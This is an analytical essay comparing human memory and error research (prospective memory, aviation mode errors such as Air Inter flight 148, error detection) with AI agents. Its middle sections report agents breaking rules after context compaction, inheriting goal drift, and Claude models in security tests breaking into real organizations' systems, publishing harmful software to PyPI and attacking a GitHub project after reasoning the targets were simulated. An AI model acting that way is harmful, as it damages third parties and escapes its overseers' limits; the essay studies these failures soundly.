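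Psychologists disagree about what brings an intention to mind. On the monitoring account, people keep checking for the cue, which uses attention and slows the ongoing task. On the spontaneous retrieval account, the cue brings back the intention with little effort. Einstein and McDaniel argue that people use both processes, depending on the task.

Several results that Dismukes reviews fit spontaneous retrieval, in which a cue brings an intention to mind without monitoring. People asked to say a word when they see "church" do much better if the word is "steeple" than if it is "sauce". People naming famous faces remember an instruction about anyone called John better than one about any man with a pipe, since naming already makes them think about names. A demanding continuous task usually causes more misses, but not if the cue is very noticeable or strongly linked to the response. If people relied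 on monitoring, the task should cause more misses in those cases too.

According to the Association for Psychological Science, deciding in advance when and where to do something has also improved performance two- to fourfold in tasks such as taking medication and exercising.

### Delayed intentions in agents

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TriggerBench*, found something similar in language models to Einstein and McDaniel's result. In one scenario, a user mentions that a cello is in the trunk of a car, the conversation moves on, and the user later writes that they have arrived. The model should then remind them about the cello.

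When the researchers asked directly ("Where is the cello?"), GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered correctly at least 98% of the time, even with 100,000 tokens of conversation. But it gave unprompted reminders over 90% of the time in the shortest conversations and less than 40% of the time in the longest.

Nobody in these scenarios had asked for a reminder, though, so the model may never have formed an intention that it could forget. Dismukes notes that the psychologists Kvavilashvili and Ellis would count only explicit intentions as prospective memory. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 with explicit requests, such as asking for a heads-up if the user forgot. The table shows the share of cases in which the model did what it should.

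| What the model should do | 2,500 tokens, no request | 2,500 tokens, request | 40,000 tokens, no request | 40,000 tokens, request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn about a risk such as the forgotten cello | 57% | 100% | 32% | 81% |
| Return to a suspended task after an interruption | 96% | 98% | 73% | 89% |
| Return to a suspended task when the user also asks for something new | 23% | 73% | 0% | 23% |

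An explicit request prevented many of the failures, which suggests that GPT-4.1 often hadn't treated the user's remark as something to act on. But in the last row, a new request was enough to make the model drop a suspended task that was still in its context, even when the user had asked for a reminder.

Newer models act more often, sometimes too often. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting gave the needed warning in 98% of ordinary cases, and in 93% at 40,000 tokens. But in short conversations where the user had already dealt with the risk, it correctly kept quiet only 44% of the time, compared with 83% for GPT-4o. Some of its advantage in giving needed warnings probably comes from a looser criterion for when to warn.

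Zhang and colleagues also put a hard maths problem between the remark and the moment to act. A Qwen reasoning model gave the reminder about 76% of the time after its shortest solutions and 40% after its longest. Among solutions of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, the rate was 47.1% after a correct answer and 37.8% after a wrong one. The researchers take this as a sign that harder problems leave less spare capacity, as demanding tasks do in people. But with 272 correct and 143 wrong solutions, the gap is only about 1.8 standard errors, so it may be due to chance.

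Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, tested formatting instructions within a single response. Three models followed them 86% to 89% of the time when writing something like an essay. Adding another task, such as maths problems or an article to summarize, lowered compliance by 1 to 20 percentage points (the abstract gives 2 to 21%) across more than 8,000 prompts. Compliance fell most for instructions about the end of the answer, including a 50-point drop in one model for a required closing phrase, while compliance with bans on particular words held up. Gamage found nearly the reverse in long conversations, where compliance fell most for a ban on bullet points. A closing phrase is more like a delayed intention than a ban is, because it is due once, after the model has written everything else, whereas a ban applies throughout the response. Each type of instruction had only six examples,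 so the ranking is tentative.

Compliance rose to between 90% and 100% when the prompt had a prominent instruction at the top and a reminder at the end. Mittal attributes the rise to the greater prominence, but this version also left out the original writing task. The models therefore had less to do, which could explain why they often did better than with no added task at all. Accuracy on a single maths problem fell by 3 to 11 points when the models also had to follow a format, a decline the monitoring account would predict for people.

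Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, tested agents on a longer schedule. They adapted Virtual Week, a board game that psychologists use to study prospective memory, into a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step the agent chooses an everyday activity, such as pouring coffee, and decides whether any deferred task is due, such as taking asthma medication at 21:00. Some tasks depend on a clock, an inbox or another channel that the agent sees only if it checks. The menu of actions also contains decoys. The score combines hits, misses and false alarms:

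F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

Liu and Gabriel tested eight models in eight set-ups. The best set-up, which let the agent switch on a regular reminder to check the hidden channels, averaged 65.1%. The abstract attributes this score to a GPT-5.4 agent, but it is the average over all eight models, and GPT-5.4 scored 79.1%. A set-up in which the agent kept a running to-do list came second, at 62.8%. This order is uncertain because each model seems to have had one run per set-up, and because it depends on the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, which scored 71.9% with the optional reminder and 47.8% with the list. Without Qwen3-8B, the list averages 65.0% and the reminder 64.1%.

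More checking did not reliably help. Across the eight models, a fixed reminder every 30 simulated minutes increased false alarms to 489, from 199 with no special support. A coordinator with three specialist agents checked the channels 1,661 times and scored 45.2% on average, while the unsupported agent checked 106 times and scored 60.0%. When a person monitors for a cue, the main drawback is slower work on the other task, but these agents often had the information and still chose the wrong actions. Liu and Gabriel built a screen version that a person could use but report no human scores, so it's unclear how well people would do on the same week.

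A separate store of intentions seems more useful. In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built one that records each pending intention with its condition and the messages it came from. At each step the system judges whether the condition holds, and it removes a one-off intention once the agent has acted on it. Removing it guards against an error people also make, because a completed intention can come back to mind and lead them to repeat the action. On PM-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 52% without a memory system, 66% with ordinary retrieval of past text, and 76% with the store. Its misses fell from 57% to 25%.

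### Handoffs and compaction

When hospital doctors change shifts, the incoming doctor depends on what the outgoing one passes on. I-PASS is a standard structure for this handoff. The outgoing doctor states how ill the patient is, summarizes the case, lists what remains to be done, and explains what might go wrong and how to respond. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points back. In a study published in 2014, medical errors fell after nine children's hospitals introduced I-PASS with staff training. The study compared periods before and after the change rather than randomly assigning hospitals, so other improvements may have contributed. It also can't show which part of the package worked.

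Compaction resembles a handoff in which the outgoing doctor leaves a note and can't be reached again. The next call to the model typically contains the system message (the developer's standing instructions), the summary and the most recent steps.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often compaction leads agents to break rules. In each episode the agent received a rule, such as not emailing anyone outside the company, did a long stretch of unrelated work, and then got a request that would break the rule. Seven models never broke a rule they could still see in full. After one compaction they broke it 30% of the time, and with no rule they did the forbidden thing 47% of the time. The rate after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

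Whether agents broke the rule depended on whether it was still in the summary. In 81 compacted episodes, agents broke the rule in none of the 18 where the summary kept it and in 40% of the 63 where it didn't. When Chen removed the rule from a summary by hand, GLM-5.1 broke it 60% of the time. Restoring the rule brought the rate back to zero.

In another test, one model wrote the summary and another continued the work. Each figure is the share of 15 trials in which the agent broke the rule.

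| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek continues | GLM continues | Claude continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Chen concludes that the result depends on which model writes the summary, not on which agent continues the task. GLM's summaries were clearly safer, but with DeepSeek's summaries the rate ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which agent took over, so the second agent matters too.

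Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules, such as a $100 spending limit, by 50 points, but raised violations of general safety norms by only 6, probably because models learn those norms in training. In a test with three models, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which the scaffold preserved, but raised violations by 50 points when the rule was an ordinary user instruction. Chen deliberately used very short summaries. As the length limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, so a system that allows longer summaries should lose fewer rules. Copying the rule back in after every compaction took about 47 tokens and prevented all violations in the main test.

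An agent can also lose track of what it has already finished. *T1* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) describes a campaign to train a model for command-line work in which 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed because the requested summary length didn't match the available context. After a failure, the scaffold kept only a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated completed work, the average run grew from 22 turns to 30, and more runs reached their time limit. This was one campaign, not a controlled experiment, but an agent with no record of its finished steps would be expected to repeat them. Reading a file twice may be harmless, but making a payment twice is not.

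A new session can also inherit drift from the original goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated trading job in which the system message told the agent to maximize profit, while other messages pressed it to favour companies with low emissions. Over 30 steps, only GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model tested, drifted from the goal. The researchers then had other models continue one of its drifted runs for ten more steps, with the whole record in view. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal on their own, continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but did not fully return to it.

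In a variant, the agent had to minimize emissions at first and then switch to pursuing profit. When models took over a run after a 32-step first phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently switched fully. Most others put new money into profitable companies but didn't sell the low-emission shares the previous agent had bought. The prompt's wording may explain some of this, because GPT-5-mini recovered much better when the system message stated that existing shares counted towards the budget it had to invest. In a similar experiment about ranking emergency patients, the effect of an inherited record depended heavily on the setting.

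The record was complete in these takeovers, and the system message still contained the original goal. Passing on more information therefore doesn't always make a handoff safer. A doctor may likewise adopt a colleague's wrong diagnosis, although I-PASS at least gives the new doctor a chance to question it.

### Weakened memories and missing text

People's memory of a suspended goal weakens, but a cue can revive it. If the technician had noticed the unopened vial of sodium chloride, he might have remembered to add it. Seeing an outside address can't remind an agent of the rule about outside email if its context no longer contains any trace of that rule. The agent can still rely on what it learned in training, or find the rule if somebody stored it outside the context. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent kept track of a ten-day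 project through 47 context resets by rereading its own files, though this is the developers' account of a single run.

Text still in the context doesn't weaken with time, so the T in the memory-for-goals formula has no direct counterpart. The amount of other text that has accumulated matters more, as does whether a new request competes for the next response. Cues help, as they do with people, which is probably why GPT-4.1 did much better when the user had asked for a reminder.

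An agent that breaks a rule may therefore have the rule in its context and fail to apply it, or may no longer have it at all. Logs of what the model received at that step would show which happened. If they aren't available, asking the agent what the rule is can help. If it can state the rule, a better reminder may be enough; otherwise someone has to supply the rule again. The same question is a poorer test of a person, because asking it may remind them of the intention.

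## Simulator studies of mode errors and lost situation awareness

People can remember every step of a job and still make what Norman called a mode error, because they misjudge the state of the system. Much of the research on these errors comes from aviation, because autopilots have many modes and researchers can watch crews use them in simulators.

### Two modes, one window

On the evening of 20 January 1992, Air Inter flight 148, an Airbus A320 with 96 people on board, approached Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. The captain had planned a different approach but switched to the one for runway 05 when the controller warned him of a delay. In his briefing he gave the descent angle as 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft descended at about 3,300 feet per minute. It hit a mountain just under a minute after the descent began, killing 87 people.

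The A320's autopilot could hold either a vertical speed or a flight path angle. One button switched between the two modes, which shared a knob and a display window. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, the window showed a 3.3-degree descent as "-3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". At the aircraft's speed, a 3.3-degree descent would have been about 1,000 feet per minute. *Mental Model*, an aviation training page, explains that designers share controls to save space and reduce clutter.

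The flight recorders didn't store the autopilot's descent mode, so investigators had to infer it. For the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), they simulated the descent in both flight path angle mode and vertical speed mode. Even the steepest angle the display window could show, 9.9 degrees, gave a descent rate of only about 3,050 feet per minute, which was slower than the actual descent, so the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical speed mode.

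Simulation couldn't show how it came to be in that mode. The captain may have forgotten to change modes, or pressed an identical button beside the knob. He may have meant to use vertical speed but dialled in the 3.3 from his briefing out of habit. The Commission also couldn't rule out a fault in the control unit, but considered it very improbable.

It is easier to explain why the pilots didn't notice the steep descent. The letters showing the mode were about a third the size of the digits. The main flight display put a box around a new mode for ten seconds, but a pilot had to look almost straight at the mode to read it. The vertical speed needle stopped at 2,000 feet per minute, and beyond that, only two amber digits showed the speed. Both pilots were busy lining up with the runway and new to the A320, with 162 and 61 hours on it. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system. Airbus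 later changed the window to show "-3300" in vertical speed mode.

### Perceiving, understanding and projecting

The engineer Mica Endsley describes situation awareness in three levels: perceiving what matters, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next. The pilots of flight 148 seem to have failed at all three. They apparently didn't take in the vertical speed. The captain noticed that the airspeed was too high, since he extended the airbrakes 28 seconds before the impact, but he treated this as a speed problem and not as a sign of a steep descent. Neither pilot foresaw the collision.

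In 1996, Debra Jones and Endsley sorted situation awareness errors from aviation incident reports and placed most of them at the first level, perception. This finding supports putting effort into displays and alerts, but the pilots wrote the reports themselves, and a missed reading may be easier to report than a misunderstood one.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied what they called automation surprises, in which an automated system does something its operator didn't expect. In the early 1990s they collected examples from pilot surveys, incident reports and training sessions, then used them to design a simulated flight that tested what pilots understood about the flight management system, the computer that flies a programmed route. Pilots could operate the system in ordinary conditions, but the simulation exposed gaps in their knowledge that could matter in unusual, hurried ones. In their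 later study in an A320 simulator, surprises still occurred, and pilots had more opportunities to intervene late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. The crew of flight 148 made this kind of error when they didn't intervene.

In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris tested whether people lose awareness when a machine does the work. Participants made navigation decisions with help from a computer adviser, which then failed. Those who had depended on it more were slower to decide after the failure and less aware of the situation. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to a shift from working actively with information to passively receiving it.

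*Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, a slide presentation by Wickens, draws on a 2013 meta-analysis he wrote with Onnasch and others. The more a machine does for people, the better they perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. People may stop watching the process or follow the machine's advice without checking the data behind it. Wickens also reviewed 15 studies of automation that shows users what it is doing or how reliable it is. Showing this information reduced the performance loss from a failure in 12 studies and increased it in none.

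### Agents that mistook a real system for a simulated one

An agent makes a mode error when it acts on a wrong belief about its setting, such as which environment or directory it is in, what it has permission to do, or which phase the task has reached. Here "belief" means a premise that the agent states in its text or that its actions depend on. For example, a command that correctly deletes every file in a scratch folder would be disastrous in a shared one.

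The best-documented cases come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached systems at Hugging Face. In six of the runs, Claude models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. The models were doing security exercises in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment, which an outside partner had built, was connected to the internet. As a result, the models initially treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise.

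| Model | Evidence that the setting was real | How the model interpreted it | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | It recognized that the target was a real company's system | In two runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5, one run | Genuine security certificates and a date in 2026 | Signs of a staged environment | Published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems |
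| Internal research model, one run | The system belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise | A sign that the target was real | Stopped, but only after breaking in |

Mythos 5 altered PyPI, a live public registry from which programmers install Python software, while believing it was simulated. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation because it didn't recognize the certificate issuers and the date seemed too late. A model's training text ends months before anyone uses it, which may be why a correct date looked wrong. When automated security scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors. The package stayed online for about an hour.

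In terms of Endsley's levels, Mythos 5 failed at the second, understanding. It perceived the evidence, since it wrote about the certificates and the date, and it correctly projected what would happen if the setting was real. Opus 4.7 fits the levels less well, because it recognized that the systems were real and went on anyway. In two of the runs it may have misunderstood what the exercise allowed. For the other two, Anthropic gives no separate reason in its accounts of the incidents, but in its general analysis it attributes all such cases to the assumption that real systems were part of the challenge.

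The people running the tests also made a mode error when they gave the models, in an open environment, an exercise that was safe only in a sealed one. This was a failure of perception, because neither company knew about the internet connection until the review. Anthropic says that checking the internet paths beforehand or monitoring the logs would have helped to reveal it. Anthropic's follow-up, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), added a fourth incident from January that the first scan had missed, so the connection had gone unnoticed for about six months. Wickens's point about people who stop watching a process applies to those who supervise agents as well as to pilots.

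### Whether the wrong belief caused the action

If a wrong belief causes an action, correcting the belief should stop the action. A pilot who is told that the autopilot is in the wrong mode will change the mode. Evidence from another incident suggests that correcting Mythos 5 was often not enough.

The news report *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) summarizes reviews that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in October. During a security test in July, the model submitted harmful code to a real project on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but the attempt failed. AISI found that the model kept trying such attacks even after repeatedly receiving information that the targets were real people unconnected to the test. It often acknowledged that it could cause harm but continued, and its reasoning frequently treated the real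 targets as simulated.

The model may therefore have come to believe the setting was simulated partly because it was pursuing the goal. RBC-Ukraine's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic*, a Ukrainian news report on the PyPI incident, relays a similar diagnosis from Anthropic, which named biased reasoning and recklessness as the two problems. In July Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. Both descriptions can be right, since a sealed environment would have prevented the harm whatever the model believed. But giving an agent better information about its setting will help less if the agent explains the information away.

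People also resist evidence that contradicts their picture of a situation, and the Commission of Investigation remarked that this resistance can be spectacular. But there is no sign that the captain of flight 148 ever considered that he might be in the wrong mode, whereas Mythos 5 wrote down the correct possibility and then argued itself out of it.

### What an agent can see, and what it may suspect

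A pilot can notice things without looking for them, such as a flashing light, a change in engine noise or a colleague's remark. An agent sees only its instructions, the results of its own queries, and whatever the scaffold adds. If it never checks which database it is connected to, no peripheral cue will alert it. The scaffold can compensate by adding the environment's name and status to every result, much as Airbus added two zeros to the display. The label has to be correct, however. In Anthropic's incidents, the only explicit statement about the setting was in the prompt, and it was false.

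Unlike a pilot on a passenger flight, an agent also has reason to wonder whether its task is a simulation, because developers test models heavily and try to make the tests realistic. Anthropic points out that a realistic target is not clear evidence that an exercise has become real. An agent can therefore mistake a test for real work, which usually does little harm, or mistake real work for a test, which can remove its reason for caution.

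Researchers have better figures on how often models correctly recognize a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) relays results from Anthropic's audits, in which an automated investigator looked inside the model for signs that it regarded the situation as a test. These signs were connected to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

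In signal detection terms, these are hits, because all the audits were tests. The figures don't include false alarms, in which a model suspects a test during real work, so the rise to 43% could mean that newer models are better at telling tests from real work, or that they suspect tests everywhere. Cheema also objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how the suspicion changes the model's behaviour.

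One remedy is for the agent to act the same way whether or not it believes the situation is real. Anthropic's guidelines for Claude, which cheema quotes, advise it to behave as if the consequences may be real. This is not enough in a security exercise, because the task itself is to attack something. The agent also needs to know which targets are allowed, and Anthropic thinks a prompt stating them clearly would probably have kept the models off the internet.

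### Rerunning the moment of error

Simulators let researchers examine what people believe at a chosen moment. In a method Endsley developed, the experimenter freezes the simulation, blanks the displays and asks the crew, for example, how high they are and what the aircraft will do next. After a crash, investigators can only infer the crew's beliefs from recordings. Researchers can also put many crews through the same situation and count how many make errors.

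The results depend on the crews and the scenarios. Before regulators approved the A320, four crews made 50 real flights and 20 simulator flights, and observers noted 97 errors. According to the Commission of Investigation, none of the errors suggested confusion between modes, yet such confusion was common when pilots trained on the aircraft. Even if the 70 flights had been independent, finding no mode errors would only have shown that the rate was probably below about 4% per flight. The Commission also couldn't establish which modes the crews had used, so on some flights they may have had no chance to make the error.

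For a similar reason, Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are not an error rate. The total includes every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, whether or not it met a real system and had to decide what to do. Estimating how often models get that decision wrong requires presenting them with it repeatedly.

Kumari reports that Anthropic replayed the GitHub incident from a particular point in the record, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The 83% rate is strong evidence that the attack was not a chance event, although it describes only one point in one run. The comparison between models is weaker evidence, because the others may have continued from the same record, which included reasoning that Mythos 5 had written, and a model may treat its own earlier reasoning differently from another model's.

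A fuller study would run agents in sealed copies of both test and live systems, and vary what the prompt says about the setting independently of the evidence the agent finds. It would count both kinds of error and pause some runs to ask the agent whether it thinks it is in a test or live system. Because the question could prompt the agent to check, the researchers would have to estimate error rates only from uninterrupted runs.

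## Observation of how experts notice and repair errors

The crew of flight 148 had just under a minute to notice that their aircraft was descending too fast, and they didn't. Most errors allow more time. People fix a mistyped word or go back for their keys, and the mistake has no further consequences. Reason's book has a chapter, *The detection of errors*, on how people catch their mistakes. He regards some errors as inevitable, so safety depends on limiting their consequences as well as on preventing them.

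### How errors come to light

According to Reason, people discover their errors when they monitor themselves, when something in their surroundings alerts or stops them, or when another person points out the error. Self-monitoring can be extremely fast. *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005) describes reaction-time experiments in which the arm muscle for the wrong response tensed too weakly to produce a movement, and the person then gave the right response. Participants made about ten of these corrected false starts for every actual error.

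The psychologist Abigail Sellen asked 75 people to record their errors and how they discovered them, and she describes nearly 600 in *Detection of Everyday Errors* (1994). In action-based detection, people notice something wrong in the action itself. The man looking after the cat might feel a round tablet between his fingers when he expects a long one. In outcome-based detection, the result surprises him, perhaps because the powder on the food is orange instead of white. A limiting function is a constraint that stops the error from going any further, such as a pill dispenser that won't open twice in one day.

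Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, reports how people discovered the errors in Sellen's diary research. They discovered 39.5% from outcomes, 11.2% from actions and 7.6% from limiting functions, while another person pointed out 15.6%. The remaining quarter were lapses, which Sellen treated separately because people usually discover them when something reminds them of what they had meant to do. A diary can't include errors that nobody noticed, so these figures don't measure how many errors people miss.

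To count missed errors, a researcher has to watch people work. Carl Martin Allwood did this in 1984 by asking 16 people to think aloud while they solved two statistics problems. Sometimes they suddenly recognized an error, and sometimes an odd result made them suspect a problem they couldn't identify. They also made routine checks without suspecting anything in particular, but these found only 2% of the errors in execution and 5% of the errors in method. Overall they noticed 69% of their errors.

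### Why people catch slips more often than mistakes

Allwood's participants noticed 87% of their execution errors, which resemble slips, but only 52% of their errors in choosing a method, which resemble mistakes. Similarly, according to the reference page *Human Error Types*, people detect 86% of their own skill-based errors on average.

A slip contradicts what the person meant to do. When the man opens the vitamins, he still intends to give the tablet from the white box, so he can notice the error by looking at what is in his hand. When he gives a double dose on Wednesday, he is doing what he planned, so comparing his action with his plan won't reveal the error. He will find out only if the cat becomes ill or somebody tells him. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Reason's point that people may still argue about whether something was a mistake after they have discovered it, because it isn't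 always clear what the ideal plan would have been.

An outsider can sometimes notice errors that the person who made the plan misses. Blavier and colleagues cite a 1984 finding by David Woods that operators easily noticed their own slips, but that a wrong diagnosis usually went uncorrected until someone new to the situation arrived. They also cite an experiment in which observers noticed an operator's mistakes more easily than the operator's slips. This makes sense if people detect slips mainly by comparing an action with the intention behind it, since an observer doesn't know the operator's intention.

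The gap between slips and mistakes varies with the task, however. In a study that Antonio Rizzo and colleagues reported in 1987, 16 people looked things up in a database over four sessions and noticed 1,097 of their 1,277 errors, or 86%. In the first version of the experiment, the difficulty of the task changed between sessions. In the second, participants looked for a different item each time, but always in the same record. Each cell of the table gives the percentage from the first version, followed by the percentage from the second.

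| How people noticed the error | Slips and lapses | Rule-based mistakes | Knowledge-based mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized it suddenly | 72%, 82% | 42%, 82% | 15%, 29% |
| Became suspicious of something odd | 4%, 4% | 35%, 10% | 57%, 37% |
| Found it in a routine check | 7%, 5% | 9%, 3% | 10%, 2% |
| Never noticed it | 16%, 5% | 14%, 6% | 18%, 32% |

In the first version, people missed all three kinds of error about equally often. In the second, they rarely missed slips or rule-based mistakes but missed a third of the knowledge-based ones. How people noticed errors differed more consistently by type. They usually recognized a slip at once, but with a knowledge-based mistake they more often sensed that something was wrong and then had to work out what. Rizzo and colleagues also found that detection improved with practice, as people became better at using feedback and clearer about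 their goals.

People generally catch errors of execution easily, but omissions are an exception because a person who forgets a step has no action to look at and isn't waiting for a result.

### Errors on ordinary flights and hospital wards

Laboratory participants usually have one task and no distractions. To study errors under normal conditions, airlines use the Line Operations Safety Audit, in which an observer sits in the cockpit on ordinary flights and records the crew's errors, including those the crew don't notice. *Error Management Training* (Thomas and Petrilli, 2004) reports that these audits found between one and five errors per flight on average, and that crews failed to detect up to half of them. Most of the errors had no consequences because airlines have several other safeguards.

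Crews therefore seem to notice a smaller share of their errors than Allwood's or Rizzo's participants did. Part of the gap may come from how auditors count errors, since early audits included deliberate departures from procedure, which a crew has no reason to "detect". But pilots must also attend to several things at once, and many small errors on a flight produce nothing unusual to see.

Nurses can have even less evidence that they made an error. Alexander describes a 1962 study in which an observer recorded 93 errors by nine nurses giving drugs, none of which the nurses noticed. More than a third were missed doses, and when a patient did badly after an error, staff blamed the illness or a poor response to the drug. The researchers estimated that about 51,000 such errors happened in a year, during which staff filed 36 reports. The estimate is rough, but even if it was ten times too high,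 there were about 140 errors for each report.

Alexander's study used 245 incident reports that airline pilots filed between 1988 and 1996. In the 224 cases where it was clear who noticed the error, air traffic controllers caught 53%, the pilot who made it caught 24%, the other pilot caught 19%, and other ground staff caught the rest. Pilots did not catch their own slips significantly more often than their mistakes, which seems to contradict the laboratory results.

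This is probably because pilots correct most slips before anything worth reporting happens. Only a fifth of the reported errors were slips, and those were the ones pilots had failed to catch in time. Controllers also see an aircraft's altitude and course, so they are well placed to notice errors that change either. Pilots themselves caught half of the 24 knowledge-based errors, possibly because the effects of misunderstanding the autopilot often appear in the cockpit before they appear on radar.

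Alexander also recorded what alerted the crew when one of the pilots caught the error. Some cases were like Sellen's outcome-based detection. For example, one pilot changed the frequency of the active radio channel when he meant to set up another, and the crew noticed when the channel went quiet. Routine checks revealed 19 of the 38 omissions that crews caught, but only 15 of the 52 cases in which a pilot had taken a wrong action.

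### What experts do differently

Experience doesn't always reduce the number of errors. In a 1992 study of office computer work, Jochen Prümper and colleagues found that experienced users made no fewer errors than novices but spent less time dealing with them. Trained airline crews also make errors on most flights, and much of their advantage comes from catching errors early or keeping them from doing harm.

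Thomas and Petrilli asked 14 experienced training captains how they notice and repair errors. The captains said that they keep a picture of how the flight should be going and watch for divergence from it. They expect to make errors, check each other's work, and treat a vague sense of discomfort as a reason to look again. Once they find an error, they make the aircraft safe and avoid dwelling on what went wrong, since a pilot who is still thinking about one error is more likely to make another. Skilled people often can't say exactly how they do something, so these interviews are better evidence of what experts value than of what works.

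In 2000 the heart surgeon Marc de Leval and colleagues, including Reason, published a study of surgery to correct the connections of a newborn's two main arteries. Major problems made death more likely, but the risk was lower when the team dealt with them well. Smaller problems also mattered, because they accumulated and teams often left them uncorrected. Some major problems are easier to fix than others, so part of the difference may be due to the problem rather than the team. But the result suggests that counting errors alone is a poor way to judge a surgeon.

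### Whether a model corrects its own output

The simplest test of self-monitoring in an AI model is to show it the same error in two places, once in outside text such as a user's message and once in its own unfinished answer, which it must then continue. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that most of the models tested corrected the external error more readily. The study's blind-spot rate, which measures the shortfall in correcting errors in the model's own answer, was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives an average of 64.5% for 14 open models.

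Many of these errors were planted, and a model might handle its own errors differently. The researchers therefore also used errors that models had made in maths and factual questions, and again found that models left some errors in their output despite having the knowledge to catch them.

The models usually had the ability to correct the error. Adding the word "Wait" after it reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, which would leave a blind spot of about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. On one set of maths problems, models used words that signal a correction almost three times as often for external errors as for their own. *Self-Correction Bench* attributes the blind spot to training text that rarely shows writers correcting themselves, so models seldom start corrections they are able to make.

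These results may overstate the problem for current agents, because the models date from 2025 or earlier and newer reasoning models often write "Wait" without prompting. Prompting a model to doubt itself may also make it abandon correct answers. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* cites work in which repeated self-refinement made answers worse. A fair test of such prompting would count the correct answers the model abandons as well as the errors it catches.

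A model's blind spot for its own errors looks more like people's difficulty noticing mistakes than their difficulty noticing slips. Someone who makes a slip, such as picking up the wrong box, can compare the action with a separate intention. A model continues from the text it has already written, so an error in that text becomes a premise for what follows.

### How often a run recovers

On a long task, an agent also gets results back from its tools, which gives it more chances to notice an error. Rahman and colleagues found that agents recovered and solved the task in about 30% of the runs that contained a mistake. This figure can't be compared directly with the 69% of errors that Allwood's participants noticed, because an agent may notice an error and still fail the task, either because it can't fix that error or because it makes a later one.

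The first error is also a poor guide to why a run failed. Bi and colleagues point out that as models get better at repairing their own work, the first mistake is less often the one that ruins the run. To get clearer cases, they took successful runs and inserted errors that made them fail. These altered runs are useful for testing tools that locate failures, but they exclude recoveries by design. Measuring a recovery rate requires a sample of errors from both successful and failed runs, with a record of whether the agent noticed each one.

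Agents can also receive evidence of an error and not use it, as happened in most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined. *Beyond the Leaderboard* describes software agents that repeated failed tool calls and reread files they had already processed, and did so more often as conversations grew longer. It also cites a study in which ten leading agents could not reliably tell which of several attempts had solved the task, which limits the benefit of making extra attempts.

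Explicit feedback helps much more. On travel-planning problems with many simultaneous requirements, GPT-4 produced a fully acceptable plan 0.6% of the time, and stronger reasoning models did so about 10% of the time. Combining such models with external programs and critics that checked the plans raised the figure to about 65% in the best case. These results come from a 2024 preprint, so current models may need less help. The checks also cover only requirements that somebody has written in a form a program can test, and Serval's reminder had the same limit.

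### Errors with and without a signal

Agents, like people, probably catch errors of execution more often than errors of planning. An agent that mistypes a file name gets an error because the file doesn't exist, but if it misunderstands the request and writes working code for the wrong problem, it gets no error message.

But the reason is different. A practised typist can tell that she has hit the wrong key without looking at the screen. Models are much less reliable at catching simple errors without external feedback. Serval's model never corrected the altered count in its own earlier reply, and the blind spot in *Self-Correction Bench* also appeared on trivial tasks. For an agent, whether an error produces a signal may therefore matter more than whether it arose in planning or execution.

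In the coding run that Deshpande and colleagues annotated, one mistake led to both a strange-looking printout and an empty search result. The agent remarked on the printout, but the empty result looked the same as a correct search for files that don't exist. If the tool had also reported what it had searched, such as several thousand entries of one character each, the problem would have been as visible in the search result as in the printout.

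Better messages can't reveal an omission, because a step the agent never takes returns no result. Routine checks revealed half of the omissions that airline crews caught, and an agent could likewise compare its finished work with the original request before it declares the task done. It should use the request itself rather than its own summary, which may have left out the same step.

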